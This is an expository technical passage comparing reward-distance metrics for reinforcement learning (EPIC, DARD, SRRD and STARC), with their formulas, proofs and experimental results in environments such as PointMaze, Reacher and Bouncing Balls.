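The baselines looked better in some harder tasks. Gleave and colleagues rewarded Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for running or backflipping in either direction. EPIC gave about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards, to every pairing of running with flipping. ERC gave 0.37 when the two were in the same direction and 0.93 when they were in opposite directions, a useful distinction that EPIC did not make. Gleave and colleagues consider ERC attractive in some circumstances but advise against relying on it alone. NPEC often exceeded 1 in Hopper,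 which would be impossible if it were computed exactly.

The run times are for the 25 comparisons among the five PointMass rewards.

| Method | Time | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick version | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full version | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
| Training policies (estimate) | 4 hours 6 minutes | – |

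The quick version of EPIC is over 800 times faster than training policies, while the full version only halves the time. PointMass is an easy task, and training each policy takes about 16 minutes. Quick EPIC would save more time on tasks where policies take days to train, provided the reward is still quick to evaluate.

### Four learned rewards in a maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, where the agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The training and test mazes differ only in the position of the wall, but a policy that works in the first runs into the wall in the second. Gleave and colleagues learned every reward in the training maze and measured every distance there.

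The tests covered four ways of learning a reward. Regression fits a neural network to the true reward's values on sampled transitions. Preference learning fits a network to choices between pairs of trajectories, which in these tests were only five steps long. The other two methods are versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels, choices and demonstrations, so the data contained no human mistakes.

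Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL. It trains a reward and a policy, called the generator, in alternation:

1. The generator acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's transitions from the generator's.
3. The generator trains on a reward that is high wherever the discriminator takes a transition for the expert's.

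The discriminator contains a function f(s, a, s') = g + γh(s') − h(s), where g is the learned reward and h is a potential meant to absorb any shaping. The learned reward depends only on the state in state-only AIRL, and on both the state and the action in state-action AIRL.

To measure EPIC distance, Gleave and colleagues collected transitions with three policies. The first took random actions and so wandered widely. The second, an expert trained on the true reward, spent most of its time near the goal. The third was a mixture that switched between the other two with a probability of 0.05 at each step, or about once every 20 steps.

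They then trained new policies from scratch on each learned reward, nine times per maze, and scored them with the true reward. The table gives EPIC distances under the mixture and the corresponding correlations. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Correlation | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 1.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
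| Regression | 0.026 | 0.999 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.057 | 0.994 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.404 | 0.67 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| State-action AIRL | 0.894 | −0.60 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The two rewards with small EPIC distances produced good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones. EPIC therefore correctly predicted which rewards would work in the unseen maze without using any transitions from it.

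Within the good group, distance did not predict the rewards' ranking. In the unseen maze, the preference reward did better than regression, which did slightly better than the true reward. The 95% intervals for preferences (−4.88 to −5.22) and the true reward (−5.82 to −7.14) don't overlap. A policy trained on the true reward can evidently do worse than one trained on an approximation, perhaps because the approximation is easier to optimise. EPIC doesn't capture this difference, because it measures how close a reward is to the true one, not how easily an agent learns from it.

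The table therefore supports a coarse prediction, based on four learned rewards in one maze with two wall positions. Gleave and colleagues also measured rewards saved partway through training and found that distance and regret tracked each other closely, but these additional points come from the same four methods in the same task. Regression and preference learning also had an advantage, because they were trained on the same kinds of rollout used to measure the distance. The paper leaves rewards learned from noisy, biased human data to future work. Later comparisons, including those in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found settings where EPIC did worse.

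A large distance does not always mean a bad policy, either. In an earlier version of the EPIC paper, which has different figures for the same four methods, state-action AIRL had a distance of 0.390 under the mixture. Policies trained on its reward earned −6.91 in the training maze, close to the expert, but −28.5 in the test maze. Gleave and colleagues compare such cases to a reward function that encodes the expert's route and gives reward only for the states along it. Such a function produces the right behaviour in the training maze but not once the wall has moved.

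### Why AIRL's rewards failed on retraining

AIRL's generators became good at the task while it was learning its rewards. In the training maze, they earned −5.43 with state-only AIRL and −5.05 with state-action AIRL, about the same as policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished rewards did very badly in the same maze, so anyone who judged AIRL by its generators would have wrongly concluded that it had learned the reward.

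Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes, but not on those a new policy makes. The training procedure makes this plausible. The generator learns from a reward that keeps changing, and whenever it strays from the expert's behaviour, the discriminator learns to give those transitions a lower reward. By the end, the generator stays close to the expert's path, so the discriminator gets little new data from the rest of the maze. A new policy starts by moving at random through those other parts, with only the final reward to guide it.

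State-action rewards have a further weakness when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues show that a reward depending on states and actions can hide shaping that is harmless only under the training dynamics. In the two-state environment, suppose a method learns R_B as a function of state and action, ignoring where the agent lands:

| | a0 | a1 |
|---|---|---|
| In state 0 | 0 | 2 |
| In state 1 | −2 | 0 |

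In the original environment, this is just R_A with shaping. If the effects of the actions are swapped, so that a1 leads to state 0 and a0 to state 1, an agent trained on the table will always take a1, remain in state 0 and receive a reward of 2 at every step. Under R_A, its return from then on is 0, the worst possible.

EPIC does not detect this error if it uses only transitions from the original environment. The canonical forms of R_A and the learned table agree on those four transitions, so the distance is 0. The distance is 1 on the four transitions of the swapped environment. The wall in PointMaze is a much milder change, because the agent can still reach mostly the same places. Gleave and colleagues warn that the distance cannot detect errors on transitions that become possible only in deployment.

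Hidden shaping can't be the whole explanation for AIRL's failure in PointMaze, because the new policies failed before the wall moved. State-only AIRL also failed, although Fu and colleagues had reported that its rewards produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour after a change of environment.

Short training may partly explain AIRL's bad scores. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL for one million steps and kept the best of five runs. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts a PointMaze reward as learned only after four million steps. Rewards saved after that point gave consistently good results in a changed environment when a new policy was trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports successful transfer to more complicated mazes with the same combination of algorithms.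 The bad scores are therefore weak evidence against AIRL as a method, but they are still a fair test of EPIC, because EPIC only has to show that these particular rewards were poor.

### Mirage and the choice of coverage

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to make the metrics give misleading results. It is identical to the true reward except near one state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the unseen one, as bad as those trained on the worst AIRL reward.

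The EPIC distance from the true reward depends on how the transitions were collected:

| Reward | Random actions | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| State-action AIRL | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 |

For the four learned rewards, changing the coverage distribution alters each EPIC distance by less than a factor of two and leaves the ranking the same. The baselines, NPEC and ERC, vary more. With random actions, the NPEC distance from the true reward is 96 times as large for the reward learned by state-only AIRL as for the one learned from preferences, but with the expert it is only twice as large. The same ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC, and only from about 8 to 5 for EPIC.

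Mirage, by contrast, gets a lower EPIC distance than any of the learned rewards under random actions or the expert, because the agent almost never goes near the mirage. Under the mixture, the expert's moves take the agent round the wall and the random ones then lead it off the direct path, so it visits the mirage often enough to reveal the error. The baselines have the same problem. ERC, for example, gives Mirage a distance of 0.035 under random actions and 0.166 under the mixture.

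The imprecision of the random-action result is a warning sign. Its 95% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.035, a tenfold range, whereas the intervals for the learned rewards are within 1% of the mean. The interval is wide because a few rare transitions have a large effect on the estimate, and some samples contain more of them than others. The result from the expert's transitions shows no such warning sign, since the upper end of its 95% interval is only 0.0001.

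Spreading the coverage as widely as possible doesn't solve the problem. Gleave and colleagues tried drawing states and next states independently, which produces physically impossible jumps across the maze. Mirage's distance from the true reward was still below 0.001, while the distances for regression and preferences rose to about 0.40 and 0.43. The researchers also tried coverage from an agent taking random actions while confined to a tiny square away from the goal. Regression's distance was then 0.71, larger than state-action AIRL's 0.56.

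A theorem by Gleave and colleagues supports the advice to cover plausible transitions. It puts an upper limit on regret that is proportional to the EPIC distance multiplied by a factor K. For every transition, K times its coverage probability must be at least the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. The optimal policy for Mirage heads for the mirage. If the coverage distribution gives transitions there very low probability, K must be very large, and even a very small EPIC distance guarantees almost nothing about regret.

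This advice is harder to follow when the true reward is unknown. Michaud, Gleave and Russell note in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) that this is exactly when reward learning is useful. Gleave and colleagues trained the expert for their mixture on the true reward, and they knew where they had put the mirage. Recorded demonstrations could replace the expert, but they might not include states near an unknown error.

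Training a policy on the learned reward finds such errors more directly, because the policy learns to reach whatever the reward overrates. Training on Mirage exposed the problem at once, in the same maze where EPIC with random actions had given a distance of 0.017. Adding that policy's transitions to the coverage distribution would bring the mirage into the comparison, but it would require the training run that EPIC was meant to avoid. Gleave and colleagues present EPIC as a complement to other tests, and say that developers should still test the trained policy before deployment.

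## DARD and SRRD: comparing rewards when transitions are impossible or missing

EPIC did well in PointMaze partly because the true reward in that task depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. Networks trained on this reward tend to ignore the next state too, which reduced the effect of a weakness in EPIC, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Blake Wulfe and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute.

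To remove shaping, EPIC averages the reward for leaving a state over randomly drawn next states. In a physical environment, no action connects most of these pairs of states. A home robot, for example, would have to teleport across the room. A hand-written reward may still give a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network has been trained only on movements the robot could make, so its output for a jump is close to arbitrary. Evaluating a network on inputs unlike its training data is called an out-of-distribution query. EPIC includes these outputs in its averages, so they affect the canonical rewards of even ordinary transitions.

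Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in 2022 to avoid most of these queries. A later method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), handles the related case where many transitions have no reward value.

### How DARD removes shaping

DARD needs a transition model T, which gives the probability of each next state. T can be a simulator or a network trained on recorded movements. The transformed reward is

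C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ · E[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γ · E[R(S', A, S'')]

The action A comes from a chosen distribution, as in EPIC, but the next states are drawn differently. S' is a next state of s, drawn from T(s, A), and S'' is a next state of s', drawn from T(s', A). DARD is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over the coverage distribution.

In the two-state environment, raising R_A's reward for the impossible transition (0, a0, 1) to 100 produced an EPIC distance of 0.84 from the original. The DARD distance is 0 because its formula never uses that transition.

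Shaping still cancels. If R' is R shaped by a potential Φ, each term of the formula gains the following:

| Term | Added by shaping |
|---|---|
| R'(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R'(s', A, S'')] | γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R'(s, A, S')] | −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R'(S', A, S'')] | −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')] |

The right-hand column sums to zero for any transition model T. An inaccurate model therefore cannot produce a nonzero distance between two rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping.

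For the cancellation to work, the last term must reuse the S'' from the second term. S'' is a next state of s', not of S', so the last term still includes some impossible transitions. Suppose an agent in a corridor of numbered cells moves one cell left or right at each step. For the move from cell 5 to cell 6, S' is 4 or 6 and S'' is 5 or 7, so the last term includes a jump from 4 to 7. This jump is impossible in one step, but it is much closer to the training data than a jump from 5 to 500, which EPIC would include.

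### Tests with bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting other balls that move around at random. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. They measured the distance of five rewards from the true one:

- Shaped is the true reward plus potential shaping based on the distance to the goal.
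- Feasibility equals Shaped on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones.
- Regression is a network trained to reproduce Shaped on recorded transitions.
- Shuffled regression is the same kind of network, trained on randomly paired states, actions and next states, so that its training data match EPIC's queries.
- Preferences is a network trained on comparisons between trajectories, with labels computed from the true return.

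They also trained a policy on each reward and scored that policy with the true reward, repeating the whole procedure five times. The distances below use transitions from an agent acting at random.

| Reward | DARD, balls | EPIC, balls | Return, balls | DARD, arm | EPIC, arm | Return, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
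| Feasibility | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, Regression's EPIC distance of 0.690 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05, as if the network had learned nothing. Yet policies trained on Regression did as well as those trained on Shaped. The training data appears to explain the high distance, because the shuffled network differed only in its training data and had an EPIC distance of 0.014.

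EPIC's failure in Bouncing Balls is partly by design, because Wulfe and colleagues gave the networks inputs that they expected to cause trouble on impossible transitions, such as the squared change in each ball's position. In Reacher, the networks received the plain state, action and next state, and EPIC's error was smaller.

The Reacher comparison is more informative because one of the learned rewards there was bad. Policies trained on the Preferences reward earned less than half as much as those trained on the Regression reward. EPIC puts Preferences slightly closer to the true reward, but the difference is within about two standard errors, so EPIC cannot reliably separate the two. DARD ranks them correctly, by a margin several times its standard errors. DARD also ranks them correctly when an expert supplies the transitions, with distances of 0.184 for Regression and 0.251 for Preferences,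 while the corresponding EPIC distances are 0.175 and 0.170.

DARD distance is a poor guide to how much return a policy loses. In Reacher, a distance of 0.064 corresponded to a policy that lost 60% of the return, while in Bouncing Balls a distance of 0.110 corresponded to a loss of about a tenth compared with Shaped. On this evidence, DARD can rank learned rewards within one environment, but the same distance can correspond to different losses in different environments.

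Wulfe and colleagues also tested a wider range of rewards, generating 128 for Reacher by randomly weighting the distance from the goal, the size of the action and the bonus for reaching the goal. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Much of this pattern came from the sign of the bonus, since an agent that loses reward for reaching the goal learns to avoid it. Some rewards with small distances still produced bad policies because they were too sparse for the agent to learn from in the time allowed.

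### Where DARD does worse than EPIC

The comparison is reversed in PointMaze, where Wulfe and colleagues trained a regression network and obtained DARD distances of 0.195 with random actions and 0.480 with the expert. The corresponding EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034.

DARD subtracts the average reward of neighbouring transitions. PointMaze has short time steps and a smooth reward, so neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, and the subtraction removes most of the signal but leaves the network's errors. To test this explanation, Wulfe and colleagues made the time step five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions differed more. The DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

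They had already adapted Reacher for this reason, with a longer time step and an added bonus for reaching the goal. Many robotics tasks have short time steps and smooth rewards, as PointMaze does, so the results from the adapted Reacher may overstate how well DARD works on such tasks.

Errors in the transition model can also distort DARD distances, but only between rewards that are not equivalent everywhere. If the model predicts impossible next states, DARD, like EPIC, can make two rewards look different even though they are equivalent on all possible transitions. If the model leaves out events that do happen, two different rewards can look the same. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then have a distance of zero, unless the coverage data contain some collisions.

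A mild form of this occurred in Reacher. Replacing the simulator with a learned model made almost no difference in most tests, but with the expert's transitions it lowered the distance for Regression from 0.184 to 0.143. The expert keeps the arm's tip near the target, where a small movement can determine whether the agent gets the bonus. The learned model overestimated the movements and often put the tip clearly outside the target, where rewards are easier to predict and the reward functions agree more closely.

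### What the transformation gives up

Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD on theoretical grounds. Wulfe and colleagues proved that DARD is a pseudometric and that shaping does not affect it, but they did not prove any bound on regret. DARD's transformation also removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, so two rewards that order all policies the same way can still be a positive distance apart.

The last term of DARD's formula causes a deeper problem. EPIC's canonical reward is a shaped version of the original because each correction depends on either s or s' alone. DARD's last term depends on both together and generally can't be split into a function of s and a function of s', so its canonical reward may not be a shaped version of the original.

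A ring of three states shows the effect. The agent can stay where it is or advance from state 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. The reward R_ring gives 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and 0 otherwise. R_jump is the same but also gives 10 for moving directly from state 0 to state 2, which the agent cannot do. The table uses a discount of 0.5, gives both actions equal weight and samples S' and S'' separately, as Wulfe and colleagues do.

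| Transition | R_ring and R_jump | DARD transform of R_ring | DARD transform of R_jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0→1 | 0 | 0.125 | −1.125 |
| 1→1 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 1→2 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2→2 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 2→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards agree on every possible transition, so they give every policy the same return. But their DARD distance over the six possible transitions is 0.62, only slightly lower than EPIC's 0.67. The transform of R_jump also has a different best policy. Under R_jump the agent should always advance, but under the transformed reward an agent in state 0 should stay there forever, because advancing loses 1.125 and gains back only 0.375 on the next step. Shaping never changes the best policy, so the transform of R_jump cannot be a shaped version of R_jump. The proof of EPIC's regret bound doesn't apply either, because it relies on the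 canonical reward preserving the differences in return between policies.

The ring is a harsh example, because the impossible jump makes up much of what the last term samples and the reward of 10 is deliberately extreme. In a physical environment, three short steps do not take the agent far, so a network's output for a jump of that length is probably close to its output for real movements. The remaining error was small but visible in Reacher, where DARD put Regression at 0.050 and Shuffled regression at 0.031. Wulfe and colleagues attribute the gap to these slightly out-of-distribution queries.

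Wulfe and colleagues built DARD to compare learned rewards accurately, and it does this better than EPIC. Skalse and colleagues found little difference in random environments, where DARD's correlation with regret was 0.782 and EPIC's was 0.778. But those rewards were randomly generated, not learned, so the test doesn't show how the metrics handle networks that are unreliable outside their training data. DARD's lack of a regret bound rules it out for someone who needs a guarantee, but someone choosing between two trained networks may care more that EPIC failed to distinguish the good one from the bad one in Reacher.

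### When most transitions have no reward

DARD and EPIC both assume that you can query the reward of any transition. Often you have only a table of recorded transitions and their rewards, with no way to get the rewards of other transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (April 2025), by Clement Nyanhongo and colleagues at Dartmouth College, addresses this case. Transition sparsity means that the data contain only a minority of the transitions you could form from the recorded states and actions.

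Transitions can be missing from a sample because the agent has not run for long enough, or because most transitions are impossible in the environment, which more data cannot fix. For example, a grid of 10 by 10 cells has 100 states and so 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can produce fewer than 400 different transitions.

EPIC's averages are inaccurate when rewards are missing. To estimate the average reward for leaving s, the sampling procedure adds up the rewards for a batch of transitions and divides by the batch size. If the data contain only a fraction v of those transitions, the sum omits the missing rewards but the divisor stays the same, so the average removes only vΦ(s) of the potential and leaves (1 − v)Φ(s). If the data contain none of them, the whole shaping term remains.

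Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example that has eight states and one action. Every transition has a reward of 1 plus shaping from random potentials of magnitude up to 20, so a correct method should give the same canonical reward whatever the potentials are. They computed EPIC's canonical reward for one transition in 1,000 simulations. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The canonical rewards from DARD and SRRD varied less.

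Part of this error comes from the choice of denominator. Nyanhongo and colleagues also tried dividing each sum by the number of transitions actually found, which was generally more accurate when data were sparse. SRRD still did better than the other two methods at low coverage, so the denominator alone does not explain its advantage.

### Building the SRRD form

SRRD takes its next states from the recorded data. For a transition from s to s', it uses six sets of states:

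| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| S₁ | Next states of s' |
| S₂ | Next states of s, leaving out those where the episode ends |
| S₃ | All states from which a recorded transition starts |
| S₄ | Next states of S₃ |
| S₅ | Next states of S₁ |
| S₆ | Next states of S₂ |

The construction begins with a mixture of DARD and EPIC. The next states depend on s and s', as in DARD, while the last term covers the whole sample, as in EPIC:

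C₁(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

This does not yet remove shaping. Writing φᵢ for the average potential over Sᵢ, what remains is

γ²φ₁ − γ²φ₄ + γφ₃ − γφ₂

Each of these can be cancelled by adding a reward for leaving the set in question, because shaping subtracts the potential of the state where a transition starts. The four added terms are

γ²R(S₁, A, k₁) − γR(S₂, A, k₂) + γR(S₃, A, k₃) − γ²R(S₄, A, k₄)

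where k₁ to k₄ are sets of next states still to be chosen. They bring in potentials of their own, namely γ³φ(k₁) − γ³φ(k₄) + γ²φ(k₃) − γ²φ(k₂). These vanish if k₁ and k₄ are the same set and k₂ and k₃ are the same set. Nyanhongo and colleagues choose S₅ for the former pair and S₆ for the latter, which gives the final form:

C_SRRD(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

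The choice of S₅ and S₆ makes the data more likely to contain the transitions the formula needs. In all but the last two terms, the next states follow from the states before them, so these are the kinds of transition an agent records. The last two terms, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, include many pairs of states that no action connects. But S₃ contains S₂ and S₄ contains S₁, so each of these terms has at least some recorded transitions to use.

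SRRD also avoids DARD's problem with terms that mix s and s', because each of its corrections depends on s alone, on s' alone or on neither. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and we ignore states where episodes end, the corrections amount to potential shaping plus a constant. The canonical reward then ranks policies in the same order as the original reward.

### What the proofs cover

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that SRRD removes shaping exactly when the reward is defined for every combination of states and actions in the formula, a condition that sparse data don't meet. If every state leads to every other under every action, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all give the same canonical reward, so one can outperform the others only when data are incomplete.

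For incomplete data, the paper gives a weaker result that bounds the remaining shaping. It assumes that the two samples contain the same transitions and differ only by shaping. It also assumes that almost no transitions are missing, except in terms whose next states do not follow from the states before them. Let M be the largest absolute value of the potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. The relative shaping error is then at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

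The ranking of these bounds depends on how the paper defines the error. The leftover shaping is at most 2M for all three methods. The paper divides this by Z times the number of terms that still contribute, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. SRRD gets the lowest bound because its formula has the most such terms, but the proof does not show that less shaping remains. Nyanhongo and colleagues caution that the methods may not follow this order in practice.

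They also adapt EPIC's regret bound. If π_A and π_B are the optimal policies for R_A and R_B, then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 32K‖R_A‖₂ · D_SRRD(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

where J_A is the expected return under R_A, ‖R_A‖₂ is the L2 norm of R_A, and K is the same coverage factor as in EPIC's bound. The proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, and it concerns the exact formula, not the estimate from sparse data. The bound is also loose. K is never below 1, so with γ = 0.95 the multiplier is at least 640, and a distance of 0.01 allows a regret of 6.4 times the norm of the reward.

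### Recovering equivalence from sparse data

The case for SRRD therefore depends mostly on experiments. In one, Nyanhongo and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified Bouncing Balls of the same size. They created a reward and a shaped version of it, had a randomly acting agent collect a separate sample for each, and computed the distance on the transitions the samples shared. The correct distance was always 0. They varied the number of episodes from 1 to 2,000, averaged over 200 trials, and used the Pearson distance without canonicalisation as a baseline.

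When the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, more episodes steadily increased coverage. SRRD's distance approached 0 at lower coverage than DARD's, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. When the agent could only move to adjacent cells, coverage stayed below 10% no matter how many episodes it ran. SRRD was again the most accurate, while EPIC did almost no better than the baseline.

SRRD's advantage depends on the rewards differing by shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise up to the size of the largest shaped reward, SRRD still led, but by less. With noise up to five times that size, all the methods did about as badly as the baseline.

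This design tests only whether a method recognises equivalent rewards. A distance that was always 0 would get a perfect score, so a second experiment is needed to test whether the method can also tell different rewards apart.

### Identifying agents by their rewards

In the companion experiment, a classification task, Nyanhongo and colleagues collected sets of trajectories from each of several agents with different behaviour and computed a reward for each set. They then tried to identify which agent a reward came from by looking at the nearest rewards with known labels (k-nearest neighbours). A useful distance should put rewards from the same agent closer together than rewards from different agents.

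The tests covered seven domains: the grid, Bouncing Balls, combat between drone swarms, two video games, robot manipulation and hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. Each domain had four kinds of reward. One was set by hand or taken from the task's own score, and the other three were inferred by different inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. The researchers used 70% of the rewards as labelled examples and the rest for testing, and repeated each test 200 times. The table averages the published accuracies over the four kinds of reward.

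| Domain | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 72.9% | 74.0% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Bouncing Balls | 49.4% | 52.6% | 55.5% | 58.5% |
| Drone combat | 70.0% | 74.8% | 74.2% | 80.7% |
| StarCraft II | 72.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 67.7% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Robot manipulation | 81.7% | 84.5% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Hospital records | 56.7% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 60.9% |

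SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward. Its lead over EPIC was statistically significant in 22 of the 28, and its lead over DARD in 24. The gains are moderate, averaging just under four percentage points over either method. Accuracy without canonicalisation was about six points lower than with SRRD, so much of the information that identifies an agent is already in the raw rewards.

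The lead over DARD was about five points for rewards that were not inferred and about three for inferred ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues attribute this gap to the shaping they deliberately added to the rewards that were not inferred. Inferred rewards may differ in ways other than shaping, and none of these methods removes those differences.

For DARD, Wulfe and colleagues trained new policies on the rewards and scored those policies with a true reward. Neither SRRD experiment does this. The results support using SRRD to recognise and group rewards from sparse records, but they do not show that a learned reward is safe to optimise if its SRRD distance from the true one is small.

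### What each method needs to know

EPIC needs no knowledge of the dynamics, but the rewards must have meaningful values everywhere, which learned rewards often lack.

DARD needs a good transition model and assumes the dynamics will stay roughly the same after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues suggest using DARD to check a reward that developers retrain regularly. A small distance between the new and old versions, measured on the old version's validation data, would support deploying the update, and a large one would be a reason to inspect it. This check assumes the old reward was good, and it can miss new errors in situations the old data do not cover.

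SRRD can work from recorded rewards alone, without a simulator or a reward function to query. But the records must include the ordinary transitions out of the states they contain, and the two samples must share enough transitions for their rewards to be correlated.

DARD and SRRD also take more computation than EPIC for a given amount of data. EPIC's running time is proportional to the size of the second batch. In the sampling scheme that Nyanhongo and colleagues use, the running time of DARD and SRRD grows with the square of that size. With 32,768 samples in each batch, as in EPIC's main experiments, they would need up to about 35 trillion reward look-ups, while EPIC would need 1.07 billion. With batches of 100, they would need about a million. Wulfe and colleagues kept DARD's computation manageable by sampling only 64 actions per state in Bouncing Balls and 16 in Reacher. This is practical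 with two-dimensional actions but becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows.

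## STARC: standardise rewards within one environment

STARC compares two rewards in one chosen environment. Like DARD, it uses the dynamics, but it removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping, so two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they order all policies the same way. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes STARC as a general framework for designing distances. The user makes three choices, and any that meet a few conditions give a valid distance.

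### Three choices

The first choice is a canonicalisation c, which maps each reward to a representative. The second is a norm n, which measures how large the representative is. Dividing by this size gives the standardised reward:

std(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

The third choice is a metric m, which measures the distance between two standardised rewards:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(std(R₁), std(R₂))

Skalse and colleagues set three conditions on c:

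- It must be linear, so that c(R₁ + R₂) = c(R₁) + c(R₂) and c(kR) = k·c(R).
- c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and S'-redistribution.
- Two rewards must have the same representative exactly when they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution.

The transformations in EPIC and DARD don't qualify, because they leave S'-redistribution in place.

The norm n can be the L2 norm or any other measure of length that is zero only for the zero reward, grows in proportion to the reward and obeys the triangle inequality. It needs these properties only on the rewards that c can produce. The metric m must stay within constant factors of some norm, so it can be a distance that is not itself a norm, such as the angle between two standardised rewards.

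A reward is indifferent if it gives every policy the same expected return, as the zero reward and pure shaping terms do. Its representative is zero, so STARC cannot divide it by its length and leaves it at zero. If n and m are both the L2 norm, an indifferent reward is at distance 1 from every reward that prefers some policies to others, and at distance 0 from other indifferent rewards. When distance is measured as an angle, Skalse and colleagues use 90 degrees as the distance from an indifferent reward by convention. EPIC is undefined for the zero reward.

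Standardisation treats very small rewards like any others, so 0.001R_A and R_A have the same standardised form. This is right because the two rank policies identically. But if a learned reward is nearly constant, dividing by its small norm also magnifies any noise in it.

### Value-Adjusted Levelling

The canonicalisation that Skalse and colleagues recommend for practical use is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It needs a fixed policy π and its value function V^π(s), the expected return from following π from state s under the reward R. The formula is

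c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')], with S' drawn from τ(s, a)

The right-hand side averages over the next state, so the result doesn't depend on s'. VAL gives one number for each state-action pair.

This number is the average gain or loss from taking action a now instead of following π, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of a. R(s, a, S') + γV^π(S') is, on average, the return from taking a and following π afterwards, and subtracting V^π(s) removes the expected return from following π from the start. The advantage averages to zero over the actions π selects, so π has an expected return of zero from every state under the canonical reward.

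Any policy can serve as π if it is the same for both rewards. The proof that VAL meets the conditions on c has four steps.

1. V^π(s) is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight of each transition is the discounted frequency with which π makes it after starting in s, which depends on π and τ but not on R. V^π is therefore linear in R, and so is c.
2. Adding γV^π(s') − V^π(s) to R is potential shaping with V^π as the potential. Replacing the result by its average over next states is S'-redistribution. So c(R) differs from R only by these two transformations.
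3. If R₂ is R₁ shaped by Φ, every return from state s falls by Φ(s), so V₂^π(s) = V₁^π(s) − Φ(s). In the formula for c(R₂), the reward contributes γΦ(S') − Φ(s) and the value terms contribute Φ(s) − γΦ(S'), which cancel. S'-redistribution changes neither the expected rewards nor V^π. Either way, c(R₂) = c(R₁).
4. Conversely, suppose c(R₁) = c(R₂). By step 2 we can get from R₁ to this shared representative by shaping and S'-redistribution, and from there to R₂ by the same means. So R₁ and R₂ differ only by these transformations.

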